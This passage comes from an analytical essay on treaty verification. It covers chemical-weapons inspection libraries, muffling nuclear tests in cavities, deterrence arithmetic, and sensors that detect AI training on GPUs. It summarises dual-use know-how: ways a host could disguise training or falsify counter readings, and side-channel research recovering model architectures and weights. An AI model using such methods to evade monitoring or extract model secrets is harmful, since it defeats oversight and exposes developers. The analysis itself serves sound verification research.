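Under the earlier detection formula, seismologists would have a 13 per cent chance of catching the 180-kiloton test if their estimates were uncertain by a factor of two and they accepted a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If the host carried out ten such tests, averaging the estimates would raise the chance to about 49 per cent, unless all the errors came from the same mistake about the rock. By contrast, testing more samples would not help an analyser name a nerve agent that is missing from its library.

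A disguised violation, such as AI training passed off as inference, does register on the sensor but raises no alarm.

### The chemical inspectors' library

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance, partly by inspecting commercial chemical plants. Companies worry that a full analysis of a sample would reveal trade secrets.

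The inspectors' main instrument is a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph sends the vaporised sample through a long, narrow tube, and each chemical takes a characteristic time to come out. The spectrometer breaks the molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses. Software then compares the time and the fragment pattern with a reference library.

The choice of library determines how much the inspectors learn. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2003) describes a library of about 600 chemicals from the treaty's schedules, which list the weapon agents and ingredients that members must declare. With this library, inspectors could tell whether a sample contained a scheduled chemical without learning what else was in it. A commercial library would have revealed much of the sample's composition.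 Inspectors could also purge the data from the instrument's computer afterwards.

The spectrometer still measures whatever passes through it, so the company has to trust the software and the purge.

The restricted library also produces more false positives than a commercial one. If a permitted chemical resembles a banned one and the library contains only the banned one, the software may return the banned one as the best match. The advisory board therefore wanted to add chemicals inspectors were likely to confuse with scheduled ones. A slightly larger library could protect innocent companies from false accusations while revealing little more about their products.

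Inspectors now carry a subset of the OPCW's full database and can select a smaller part of it during an inspection. The subset includes some unscheduled chemicals relevant to the treaty, but inspectors may use those entries only if the inspected state agrees, according to OPCW (2026). A state could refuse because it has something to hide or only because it wants to protect its companies, so a refusal is weak evidence of a violation.

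### Nerve agents missing from the schedules

The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, whether or not the chemical is listed in its schedules. A state that made an unlisted nerve agent as a weapon would break the treaty, but inspectors using the restricted library would not recognise the agent.

In 2003, the OPCW's advisers noted that every chemical in Schedule 1, the strictest list, had been public knowledge for more than 20 years. They believed inspectors could not detect a violation involving a new agent, except perhaps in a challenge inspection, which one member can request against another. They also thought unlisted chemicals might appeal to anyone trying to avoid detection. The Director-General agreed that verification limited to the schedules was "blinded" to such agents.

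The board knew of at least one family of nerve agents, about as toxic as the listed ones, that the treaty's negotiators had not considered, but it thought amending the schedules was impractical at that stage. The Director-General worried that releasing information about new agents could help them spread. The board proposed adding such agents to the inspectors' library and sharing the data only among member states. This might have kept the information from terrorists, but not from a member state that planned to cheat.

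On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent from another unlisted group, the Novichoks, poisoned Sergei Skripal, his daughter and a police officer in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. McLeish records in *The Skripal case* that two more people fell ill nearby in June and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

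Chemists identified the poison despite the gap in the schedules. British government scientists tested samples from the victims, and the OPCW confirmed their finding. According to an overview by the OPCW's laboratory, investigators of an alleged attack can look for any chemical, including those not in the OPCW's database. In routine inspections, by contrast, some companies insist on a restricted mode of analysis that may prevent chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample.

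Russia used the gap in its defence. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), its ambassador to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin, noted that the organisation's report did not mention Novichok and added that "the CWC simply does not contain such a concept". This was a poor legal argument, because the ban does not depend on the schedules, but it may have confused people who did not know that.

After the attack, the Director-General asked the advisory board to collect published information on new nerve agents. The board reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks, and OPCW members made two competing proposals to amend Schedule 1, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*. Members approved two amendments on 27 November 2019, to take effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* counts four new entries, three for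 Novichoks and one for carbamates, another class of nerve agent. Members must now declare facilities that make these chemicals, and the OPCW has added data on the new entries to its library.

This history is strong evidence that a list leaves a blind spot, and that the people who maintain the list may know about it for years. It is weaker evidence that a published list guides violators. By most accounts, Soviet chemists developed the Novichoks in the 1970s and 1980s, before negotiators completed the schedules in 1992. The agents may have been missing from the schedules only because the Soviet programme was secret. No one has shown publicly that inspectors sampled a plant making Novichoks and failed to recognise them.

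UNIDIR (2022), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, questions whether the amendment solved the treaty's deeper compliance problems or only hid them for a time. A state with a secret programme is unlikely to declare it because of a new entry in a schedule. The entry is more useful if inspectors visit the site for another reason and take a sample.

A longer list would not remove every blind spot either. Ricin, a plant toxin, has been on the schedules from the beginning, but the inspectors' usual method works for small molecules, not toxins. In 2003 the OPCW could not analyse toxins during an inspection. Its advisory board accepted that some risk was unavoidable if verification was to remain acceptable, feasible and affordable.

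### Muffling an underground explosion

Critics of the test ban feared that a violator could use an underground cavity to make a large explosion look like a small one, a technique seismologists call cavity decoupling. A bomb packed closely in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls may be low enough for the rock to spring back without permanent damage, which makes the waves much weaker.

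In a history of the test-ban talks, Corden recounts that the idea of muffling a test in a cavity appeared in 1959, a year after the Geneva conference, and soon became a concern in the negotiations. Suppose, for illustration, that a cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of ten. The Geneva network, meant to identify 90 per cent of events at five kilotons, would then identify that share of muffled explosions only at 50 kilotons or more. A network ten times as sensitive would bring the threshold back to five kilotons, but it would need better instruments, more stations or stations closer to the test sites.

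The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains that even a fully decoupled explosion, one muffled as much as possible by a cavity, sends out some seismic waves, and that enlarging the cavity further does not weaken them. The Council judged that, apart from tests too small to detect, only cavity decoupling and mine masking (hiding the signal behind that of a mining blast) deserved serious discussion as methods of evasion. It also found that better monitoring had made evasion harder since its 2002 study.

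A violator would need suitable geology and a large excavation, and would have to keep radioactive gases from escaping. These steps take money and time, and each may leave non-seismic traces. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) rates seismographs, detectors of radioactive material and satellite images as major sources of evidence about underground tests, which it considers the best option for anyone trying to test secretly. Seismographs are the most effective of these sources, but the report considers all the monitoring technologies necessary.

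An invented example shows how much using several kinds of sensor can help. Suppose a violator has a 70 per cent chance of escaping detection by seismographs, 60 per cent by radioactivity detectors and 70 per cent by satellites. If these chances are independent, the violator has a 29 per cent chance of escaping all three (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7).

But the chance of escaping each sensor may depend on the violator's skill. Suppose half of all potential violators are experts who escape each sensor 90 per cent of the time, while the others are novices who escape the three sensors 50, 30 and 50 per cent of the time. On average, each sensor performs as before, but an expert escapes all three 73 per cent of the time and is probably more likely to cheat. A monitoring state should therefore test its sensors together against a skilled opponent instead of multiplying the average escape rates.

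A weak signal can also lead to a visit, as in the plans of 1963. The 1996 test-ban treaty allows its members to request on-site inspections, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019), but it has not entered into force, so nobody can yet demand one. And if no sensor records any trace of a test, members have nothing to prompt a request.

### When does the risk of detection deter?

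A government may decide not to cheat even if it would probably succeed, because the penalty for failure is too high. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, borrows a condition for this from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Their model concerns a "covert adversary", who is willing to cheat but wants to stay hidden. Such a violator is deterred if

p × C > G,

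where p is the probability of detection, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the gain from cheating. The condition is simpler than the one in Coe and Vaynman's game, because it leaves out what each state could do in later periods.

Suppose the gain from a violation is worth 10 and the penalty for getting caught is 50. Any detection probability above 20 per cent is then enough to deter it. A sensor that detects 64 per cent of violations gives an expected penalty of 32, more than three times the gain. If the penalty were only 12, the monitoring state would need a detection probability above 83 per cent.

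Deterrence is easier when a violation takes many steps. If inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of catching each forbidden shipment, and the penalty is 50, a violator who needs only one shipment faces an expected penalty of 2.5 for a gain of 10. A violator who needs 20 shipments for the same gain has a 64 per cent chance of being caught at least once, and an expected penalty of 32. This is why Cankaya thinks random sampling can be enough against a covert adversary. The reasoning does not apply in a true blind spot, where the chance of detection is zero for every shipment.

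The calculation also assumes that detection leads to punishment. If honest hosts often set off alarms, a violator can claim that its own alarm was an error. Suppose a treaty covers 100 sites, one of them run by a violator, and the sensor has a detection probability of 64 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. On average, the monitoring state gets 0.64 alarms from the violator's site and 4.95 from the other 99, so only about 11 per cent of alarms are real. If it punished every alarm, it would mostly punish innocent hosts. If it therefore acts on only one alarm in ten, the violator's expected penalty falls from 32 to 3.2. That is less than the gain of 10, so cheating becomes worthwhile.

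A follow-up inspection can make the excuse much less plausible, for example if inspectors visit every site that raises an alarm, recognise 90 per cent of real violations and wrongly accuse 1 per cent of innocent sites.

| Method | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor alone | 0.64 | 4.95 | 11% |
| Sensor and inspection | 0.58 | 0.05 | 92% |

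The monitoring state can now punish every confirmed violation with some confidence, which raises the expected penalty to about 29. This requires five or six visits, about five of them to innocent sites, where inspectors may see collateral information.

A sharper sensor, with a detection probability of 75 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, would reduce the number of visits to fewer than two, and about 43 per cent of its alarms would be real. A host that insists on a very coarse sensor may therefore have to accept more inspectors. The same trade-off between instruments and visits mattered in 1963.

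Cankaya recommends testing a monitoring system before it goes into use, so that both governments know what its typical false alarms look like. Cankaya also recommends that they agree on a procedure for investigating a suspicious reading, with more disclosure at each stage until they can attribute it to a technical error or to malice. Cankaya leaves the procedure unfinished and asks readers what would satisfy both sides. This may be the hardest part of the proposal, since a host that has cheated would have reason to delay the investigation or dispute its result.

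If the gain from cheating exceeds the penalty, even certain detection does not deter a violator. With a gain of 60 and a penalty of 50, the violator comes out ahead even if it is caught. To deter it, the monitoring state would have to detect the violation early enough to take away the gain. The condition also does not apply to a state prepared to break the treaty openly, because such a state does not care about staying hidden.

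Cankaya also points out that a violator can build a copy of the monitoring system and practise against it in secret. The first real attempt might then have a good chance of success. Publication does help the violator here, because a detailed specification makes the copy more accurate. Practice is less useful against several layers of detection, since the violator must defeat all of them every time. It is also less useful against satellites and other national sensors whose capabilities are not in the treaty, because the violator can only guess how to copy them.

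### Who decides how much risk is tolerable?

American governments have usually judged treaties by a standard of effective verification. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate during the 1988 debate on the INF Treaty that this meant being able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. In 1992 James Baker added that the United States should be able to detect patterns of smaller violations, even if they posed no immediate danger.

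This standard tolerates undetected violations as long as they are too small to be dangerous. It also makes the speed of detection as important as sensitivity. A sensor that reveals a new missile force after a month may be adequate if the force takes five years to build, but even a perfect sensor is inadequate if its warning comes too late for any response. Baker's addition deals with a host that could gain a serious advantage over time by staying just within the permitted error each year.

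Officials still have to decide what counts as militarily significant, how likely detection has to be and how much time a response would take. Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, as Daley summarises it, shows that monitoring technology does not settle these questions. Scientists can narrow the range of reasonable answers by measuring detection limits, false-alarm rates and the cost of evasion. Politicians then choose how much of the remaining risk to accept.

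Daley uses cavity decoupling to show how both sides of the test-ban debate can exploit uncertainty about evasion. Opponents could assume favourable geology and successful containment, then insist that any remaining chance of evasion made a ban unacceptable. Supporters could stress how difficult the operation would be and what would happen if it failed. Both sides could cite real physics, but it did not determine how much risk was acceptable.

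The US Senate rejected the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The Union of Concerned Scientists lists the fear that small or concealed tests would go undetected as one of the reasons. Senators also worried about maintaining American nuclear weapons without testing, so better seismographs alone might not have changed the result.

It is often hard to tell whether an official who points to a blind spot wants to fix the treaty or defeat it. It helps to ask which measurement or procedure would satisfy the objection. A lower detection threshold is achievable in principle, but nobody can build a sensor that rules out every possible evasion. Daley warns that demands for such certainty can also reinforce themselves. Fear of spying leads a host to restrict access, which leaves more uncertainty. Critics use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear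 of spying.

Daley proposes that experts test possible evasions against assumptions the parties have agreed in advance. The experts would disclose their funding, state a range of uncertainty and have their results independently replicated. They could publish some of the work and give the most sensitive parts to a jointly trusted panel, which would release its conclusions but keep the methods secret. Governments could then discuss how serious a blind spot is without publishing instructions for using it. This would work only if both governments trusted the panel with their secrets and accepted its account of the results.

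## What do sensors on AI chips detect, and what do they give away?

A treaty that restricted AI training would need a way to tell training from other work on the same chips. Two studies from 2026 measured how well a sensor can do this. Other researchers have measured what an eavesdropper can learn from a chip's power draw, magnetic field or radio emissions. None of these studies measured both detection and leakage with the same sensor on the same chip, so any comparison of the two rests partly on inference.

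All the chips in the sensor experiments were NVIDIA graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and carry out much of the world's AI computing.

### Why training leaves a distinct trace

A neural network passes data through a series of layers, each of which combines the data with its own parameters. Inference consists only of this forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter contributed to the error in the output, and an optimizer update, which adjusts the parameters. The cycle then repeats with new data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, report training cycles of 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for three models with 13 to 21 billion parameters.

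The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a passage of text takes about three times as much computation as running inference on it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that no developer can avoid this extra work, because a chip that skipped it would not be training. But a monitor cannot apply the ratio directly, because a power sensor measures how much energy the chip uses each second, not how much text it has processed. A chip running inference on three times as much text would use roughly as much energy as one that was training.

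The optimizer update is easier to recognise because the chip draws less current during it. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations and fetch 5 × 10¹² bytes from memory each second. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it has to perform 200 operations for every byte it fetches. The forward and backward passes can come close to this because they use each weight on many pieces of data at once. The update does only a little arithmetic on each weight, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time, waiting for data from memory. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this drop in current made training stand out more than anything else.

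Average arithmetic per byte is not enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 kinds of non-training work on one data-centre GPU, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. A monitor therefore also has to track how the readings change over time.

### Nine counters, once a second

NVIDIA's GPUs have built-in counters that any program on the computer can read without slowing the chip. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of them once a second. These counters measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is occupied, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and how much data the chip sends to and receives from the rest of the computer.

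The experiments covered nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to some of NVIDIA's most powerful data-centre chips. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference, on AI models with up to 671 billion parameters. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. The researchers built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to decide whether a 30-second stretch of readings came from training.

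The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It recognised 98.9 per cent of training and had a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, which would produce many false alarms across a large fleet of chips. In the bell-curve model used earlier, these detection and false-alarm rates correspond to a d of about 4.2, where detection has almost levelled off.

The classifier was 98.15 per cent accurate even with five-second windows, each containing only 45 numbers (five readings from each of nine counters). With so little data, it might have learned to recognise the particular programs in the collection rather than training in general. In the main test, the researchers held out whole runs, but other runs of the same program could remain among the examples it learned from. In a stricter test on undisguised work, they held out every run of a program, and accuracy still averaged 97.6 per cent. This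 largely resolves the concern for the kinds of work they tried, although real data centres run a wider variety.

The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, it was right at least 99 per cent of the time on undisguised work. It did much worse when trained on a single consumer model, and its error rate on data-centre chips was often above 50 per cent. A monitoring state would therefore need examples from several kinds of chip, preferably including some similar to those it had to monitor.

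None of the experiments used more than eight GPUs at once, whereas developers train the largest models on many thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be easier to recognise, because the chips must exchange so much data. This traffic helped the classifier in their eight-GPU tests, but its pattern could look different on a network of thousands of machines.

### The current of one chip, ten million times a second

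Gargiulo and Kulp measured only one quantity, current, rather than nine, but sampled it much faster. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a data-centre GPU. The probe is a coil that picks up the magnetic field around the wires, so it does not depend on the computer's software. They recorded five-second traces at about 10 MHz, or roughly 50 million readings each.

The 930 recorded traces of undisguised work covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The classifier sorted traces into training, inference and everything else, and was right 97 per cent of the time on models that were not in its training data. Always answering "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

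To find out how much of this speed was necessary, they reduced the sampling rate of the recordings step by step and tested the classifier at each rate:

| Samples per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9.77 million | 96.6% |
| 4.88 million | 97.0% |
| 2.44 million | 96.6% |
| 1.22 million | 95.8% |
| 610,000 | 96.8% |
| 305,000 | 96.1% |
| 153,000 | 94.9% |
| 76,000 | 92.1% |
| 38,000 | 94.6% |

Cutting the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 38 kHz, lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, or about 19 more mistakes in 930 traces. Small differences between rows mean little. Accuracy rises from 92.1 to 94.6 per cent when the rate falls from 76 to 38 kHz, but the slower recording was made from the faster one and cannot contain more information. The rise must come from how the classifier used the data, and a gap of two or three points between other rows could have the same cause.

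A slower sensor did almost as well because at least 98.5 per cent of the current signal's power lay below 20 kHz in every phase of training and in inference. A sensor that takes 38,000 samples a second can follow changes up to 19 kHz, so it captures nearly all of that power. The phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz, which suggests that a much slower sensor might also work.

The researchers made detection easier by ensuring that every training trace contained at least one complete optimizer update. If a large run went longer than five seconds between updates, some traces would contain none, and the monitor would have to record for longer. The researchers also tested only one kind of inference, in which the models processed a block of text in one go, as they do when they read a user's question. The models did not write an answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), which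 puts more strain on memory and less on the arithmetic units. Writing answers makes up much of what a commercial data centre does, and it might be easier or harder to tell from training.

The figures of 98.2 per cent for slow counters and 97 per cent for a fast probe do not show that the counters detect training better, because the counters were tested on a choice between two answers and the probe on a choice among three. The counters also measured nine quantities, some of which, such as memory use, the probe could not measure.

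When operators disguised training in ways that were new to the classifier, the detection rate in the hardest case fell to about 43 per cent with the counters and to between 48 and 88 per cent with the probe. An additional check raised the probe's rate to at least 98 per cent.

### What eavesdroppers have recovered

A host state that runs AI models has at least three kinds of secret to protect: a model's architecture, its weights, and the text that users send to it and receive from it. The architecture is the number, type and size of the model's layers. Training produces the weights, and anyone who has both the architecture and the weights can run the model. Researchers have tried to recover all three kinds of secret from side channels.

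*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable to infer the architecture of the network the GPU was running. The sensor had to be within millimetres of the cable, which makes the method awkward for theft. The placement is more worrying for verification, because Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their probe around the same kind of cable, so the signal that reveals training can also reveal the architecture, at least on the hardware of 2022.

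In a newer study, *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues worked from further away. They picked up faint radio emissions from five models of consumer GPU with an antenna that fits in a backpack. They tested 260 networks that were new to their software, including image-recognition networks with up to 152 layers. At one metre, their usual distance, the software identified the type of layer correctly for 97.6 per cent of the running time and got 94.0 per cent of the layers' settings, such as their sizes, right. With one of the GPUs, it identified 87 per cent of the layers at five metres, but only 42 per cent at seven. Walls of wood, glass and concrete made little difference.

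To show that the recovered architectures were useful, Xiao and colleagues rebuilt four of the image networks and trained them on the same data as the originals. The copies performed within about one percentage point of the originals. A thief would still need the data and the computing power, which cost far more for a leading language model than for an image network.

When the software had learned from one generation of GPU and the victim used another, accuracy fell and it identified about 70 per cent of the layers. The researchers also recorded traces from some well-known language models and thought their method could extend to them, but they did not reconstruct those models. They left models spread over several GPUs for later work. Leading language models usually run that way, so the result is strong evidence about single consumer chips but weaker evidence about AI data centres.

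Weights are much harder to obtain. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network running on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU for devices such as robots. They placed a probe directly over the exposed silicon, took 20 billion samples a second, chose the network's inputs and typically needed 100,000 or more recordings. They regard recovering a whole model as a remaining challenge.

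The same researchers tried a weaker form of access on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU, which was running a language model with about a billion parameters. Their radio receiver was one metre away, behind a pane of glass, and took 4 million samples a second. Given the values of seven neighbouring weights, they tried to identify an eighth from 5,106 candidates. In three examples, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. A random ranking would put it at about 2,550th on average. This took 2 million recordings, and Horvath and colleagues say the result is not yet practical for theft. However, the radio signal clearly showed how many tokens the model produced, because each token required a separate pass through the network.

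A thief may not need every weight, because many developers adapt a public model by adjusting a small part of it, and only that part is secret. The number of weights alone gives much better protection to a developer who trains a model from scratch.

Of the secrets that sensors can give away, users' text most affects people outside the laboratory. Some language models use a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens in 32-token passages from only a record of which experts the model had used. Adding noise to the record reduced the leak but did not stop it.

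The choice of experts reveals a lot about the tokens a model processes. One of the models on the H200 uses 4 of its 32 experts at a time. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 out of 32, so a single choice can carry up to 15 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most 17 bits. Some choices are more likely than others, so each carries less than 15 bits in practice, but the model makes a new choice in one layer after another, and there are usually many layers.

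Nuriyev and Kulp started from a complete record of the expert choices. They describe physical side channels as one way such a record could leak. Their 91.2 per cent figure is evidence of how sensitive the record is, but it does not show that a sensor on the power cable could produce one. Someone would have to work out from the sensor's readings which experts were active for each token, while the chip might be serving many users at once.

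### Is there a rate that keeps detection and removes leakage?

The following table puts the measurements with a known sampling rate in order, from slowest to fastest.

| Samples per second | Study | Sensor and hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in counters on nine GPU models | Detection: training or not, 98.2% correct |
| 10,000, reduced from 8 million | Xiao and colleagues | Radio receiver 1 m from five consumer GPUs | Leakage: 97.6% of layer types, 94.0% of layer settings |
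| 38,000, reduced from 10 million | Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on the power cables of one H200 | Detection: training, inference or other, 94.6% correct |
| 4 million | Horvath and colleagues | Radio receiver 1 m from an RTX 4090, through glass | Leakage: partial information about single weights |
| 10 million | Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on the power cables of one H200 | Detection: training, inference or other, 97% correct |
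| 20 billion | Horvath and colleagues | Probe on the bare silicon of a Jetson Orin Nano | Leakage: all 288 weights of one layer |

A limit of 38 kHz would preserve most of the detection capability and is far below the rates at which studies in the table recovered information about weights. But it is almost four times the rate at which Xiao and colleagues reconstructed architectures, so a host state would have good reason to reject an assurance that a 38 kHz sensor could not reveal how its models are built.

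A 38 kHz probe would probably leak a good deal about the architecture, but the evidence is indirect. Xiao and colleagues took 8 million samples a second from a radio band near 5 GHz, removed bursts of noise, and then averaged the result down to 10,000 samples a second. A current probe with a 10 kHz limit would never receive the radio signal, and could not remove the noise at the higher rate first. Their networks were also mostly smaller than the language models on the H200, and ran on different chips. However, a treaty sensor would be much better placed than an eavesdropper in a corridor, because it could stay attached to one chip for months with the host's permission.

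The time a chip spends on each layer gives a rough idea of how low the limit on a sensor's sampling rate might have to be. ResNet-101, an image network with 101 layers, takes around 0.1 seconds to run on a fast GPU, so each layer takes about a millisecond. A sensor that takes 10,000 samples a second gets about ten readings per layer. At 100 samples a second, each reading covers about ten layers, and the boundaries between them blur. The sampling rate at which individual layers become distinguishable may be one of the points where the harm to the host jumps.

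If the differences between the phases of training lie mostly below 200 Hz, a sensor taking about 400 samples a second should follow them, but it would get less than one reading for each layer of ResNet-101. A few hundred hertz is therefore a plausible place to look for a sampling limit that preserves detection and hides the individual layers. Gargiulo and Kulp tested no rate below 38 kHz, though, so the range between that and the built-in counters' one reading per second is still unexplored.

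Limiting the sensor to a few hundred hertz may protect the host less than this calculation suggests, for two reasons. In a larger model, the chip may spend much longer than a millisecond on each layer, so even a slow sensor could take several readings per layer. A data centre may also repeat the same computation thousands of times. If the readings fall at slightly different moments each time, an analyst can combine them into a more detailed picture than one run would give. A treaty might therefore have to limit how long the sensor keeps its readings as well as how often it takes them.

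The sampling-rate figures also apply only to undisguised work, but a monitoring state would care most about an operator trying to hide training. Detecting disguised training may depend more on fast measurements than detecting ordinary work does. If so, the monitoring state would need a higher minimum sampling rate than the table of accuracies implies, and the range of acceptable settings would be narrower.

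Part of this uncertainty could be removed with little effort, because Gargiulo and Kulp have published all their recordings. Someone could train a second classifier to guess which of the 17 models produced each trace, and test it alongside the first at every sampling rate. Random guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. If the second classifier's accuracy fell to that level at some rate while the first still recognised training, this would be direct evidence that limiting the sampling rate can protect a secret without preventing detection, at least for this chip and this secret. If its accuracy never fell that far, the limit would have to apply to something other than the sampling rate.

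### Do slow counters preserve privacy?

Rahman and Tajdari describe their counters as privacy-preserving because the readings do not include the model's weights, training data or settings. However, they did not test whether an analyst could infer any of this from the readings. The germanium detector on the *Slava* had no access to the warhead's design either, but the spectrum it recorded contained some information about the design.

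Arithmetic does support the claim for the largest secrets. Suppose each of the nine counters can show about 1,000 distinguishable values, or 10 bits. Together they can reveal at most 90 bits a second. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each contains 16 billion bits, so one chip's counters would need more than five years to transmit it, even if every bit of every reading were about the weights. In fact, almost all of each reading reflects how busy or how warm the chip is. A probe that takes 38,000 samples of 12 bits each second has a ceiling of 456,000 bits a second, and could in principle transmit the same model in under ten hours. These ceilings are upper limits, not estimates of how much would actually leak, but only the counters' ceiling is low enough to reassure a host by itself.

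The maximum leak rate rises with the number of chips. If a monitoring state read the counters of 10,000 chips, they could together reveal up to 900,000 bits a second, enough to leak a model with a trillion weights in about 200 days. It is very hard to imagine how anyone could extract weights from temperatures and memory use, so the practical risk still seems small. However, the host would be relying on what the counters measure as well as on how slowly they report.

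Users' text is similarly protected because the counters could not reveal all of it. If one chip handles 1,000 tokens a second and each carries only 3 bits of information that an observer could not have guessed, the text carries 3,000 bits a second, over thirty times the ceiling for the counters. The counters might still show when a service was busy or how long its answers were.

An architecture is a much smaller secret, since ten numbers of 10 bits each might describe the main features of a language model. The nine counters could in principle reveal those 100 bits in about a second. The memory counter, which reports how many megabytes are in use, gives a fairly direct indication of the model's size. For example, a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits takes up 16 gigabytes. The reading also includes working data, and some software reserves more memory than it needs, so it does not give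 the model's exact size, but a host that wanted to keep the size secret could not regard this counter as harmless.

Over several months, the counters would also show when training began and stopped, how many chips took part, how often the run failed and how much of the host's capacity stood idle. A competitor could learn from this how efficiently a laboratory works, and a foreign government could learn how much computing power was available in an emergency. A low sampling rate would not hide this information, because chip use changes over hours and days.

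A treaty does not need everything these sensors expose. One version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier first separates AI from other work, then training from inference. The second step uses only how memory use, power and clock speed vary, not their absolute levels, so a treaty could keep those levels from the monitor at this step. The first step depends heavily on the levels. Hiding them there too would mean either running the step inside a device that reports only the result or accepting lower accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp also use only measures that do not depend on the absolute size of the current.

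### Who can falsify the readings?

Software on the host's computers reads the built-in counters. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator who controls this software could report invented values, or replay readings from permitted work while the chip was doing something else. A better classifier would not help, because it would be analysing false data.

Rahman and Tajdari accept this and state what their results assume. They consider two kinds of evader. The first is a customer who rents chips from a cloud company and does not control the computer's underlying software. The company can read the counters itself, so the results apply fairly directly. The second is an operator who owns the chips. This is the case that matters for a treaty, because the host state could control everything in the building.

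For an operator of this kind, the researchers would require three safeguards in hardware. The monitoring program would have to read the counters by a route that the operator could not alter. The chip would have to sign each reading with a secret key and tie it to a particular request, so that nobody could substitute an old reading. It would also have to check that the monitoring program and the classifier were the agreed versions. The researchers tested none of these safeguards and present building them as the next problem to solve. Until someone does, the 98.2 per cent figure shows only how much information the counters contain when nobody has tampered with them, and cannot be used to estimate how well they would catch a dishonest state.

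Either side could have reason to distrust the safeguards, depending on who makes the chips. If the host's own industry designs them, as Huawei does in China, the monitoring state has to trust that industry's counters and keys. If the chips come from the monitoring state's industry, the host may suspect that the protected part of the chip reports more than the treaty allows.

A current probe bypasses the host's software. An operator can mislead the monitoring state only by changing what the chip physically does, which usually slows training. But the monitoring state would need access to the inside of the computers, seals or other protection against tampering, and probably a continuous presence on the site. Gargiulo and Kulp recognise these drawbacks, which treaty negotiators would have to weigh against alternatives such as network taps.

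The host would also need to trust the probe. The experiment produced its 38 kHz recordings by recording at 10 MHz and then removing the extra detail. A host state would not accept this, because someone could keep the detailed recording. It would want electronics that blocked fast changes before the instrument recorded anything, and the right to test them, much as Open Skies inspectors tested cameras against a painted target. Testing the electronics should be easier than testing a camera, because the host could feed in signals of known frequencies and measure which ones came through.

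A slow power meter outside the host's control could provide a partial check on the counters. In 49 of their runs, Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into an ordinary smart plug that recorded its total power once a second. For undisguised work, the plug's readings rose by 0.97 watts for every extra watt that the GPU reported, with a typical error of 38 watts, so a gross falsification of the GPU's readings would stand out. The plug also registered activity in the rest of the computer that the GPU's counters missed.

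A more careful operator could report permitted work that drew about the same power as the hidden training, and the totals would then agree. To catch this, a verifier would have to recognise training from the meter's readings alone. The current-probe results are little help in judging whether that is possible, because the probe does not respond to changes slower than 34 Hz and so cannot measure steady power. Rahman and Tajdari used the plug to check the GPU's power readings, and their classifier relied on all nine counters. A slow external meter would be harder to falsify than the counters and would reveal less than the fast probe, but neither study measured how well such a meter could detect training on its own.

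## Can coarse sensors that run all the time replace sharper ones?

Persistent monitoring means measuring continuously or at short regular intervals, rather than during occasional inspections. For example, a power meter that takes one reading a second reveals little at any moment, but it can run for months. A host state might prefer persistent monitoring because each reading is crude. The monitoring state would accept it only if many crude readings together supported a reliable verdict.

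### Adding up sixty days of readings

Suppose a sensor has a 5 per cent chance of detecting an ongoing violation on any one day. If the days are independent, it has about a 95 per cent chance of detecting the violation within 60 days, because the chance of missing it every day is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5 per cent. False alarms accumulate in the same way. With a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each day, a compliant host has a 45 per cent chance of at least one within 60 days.

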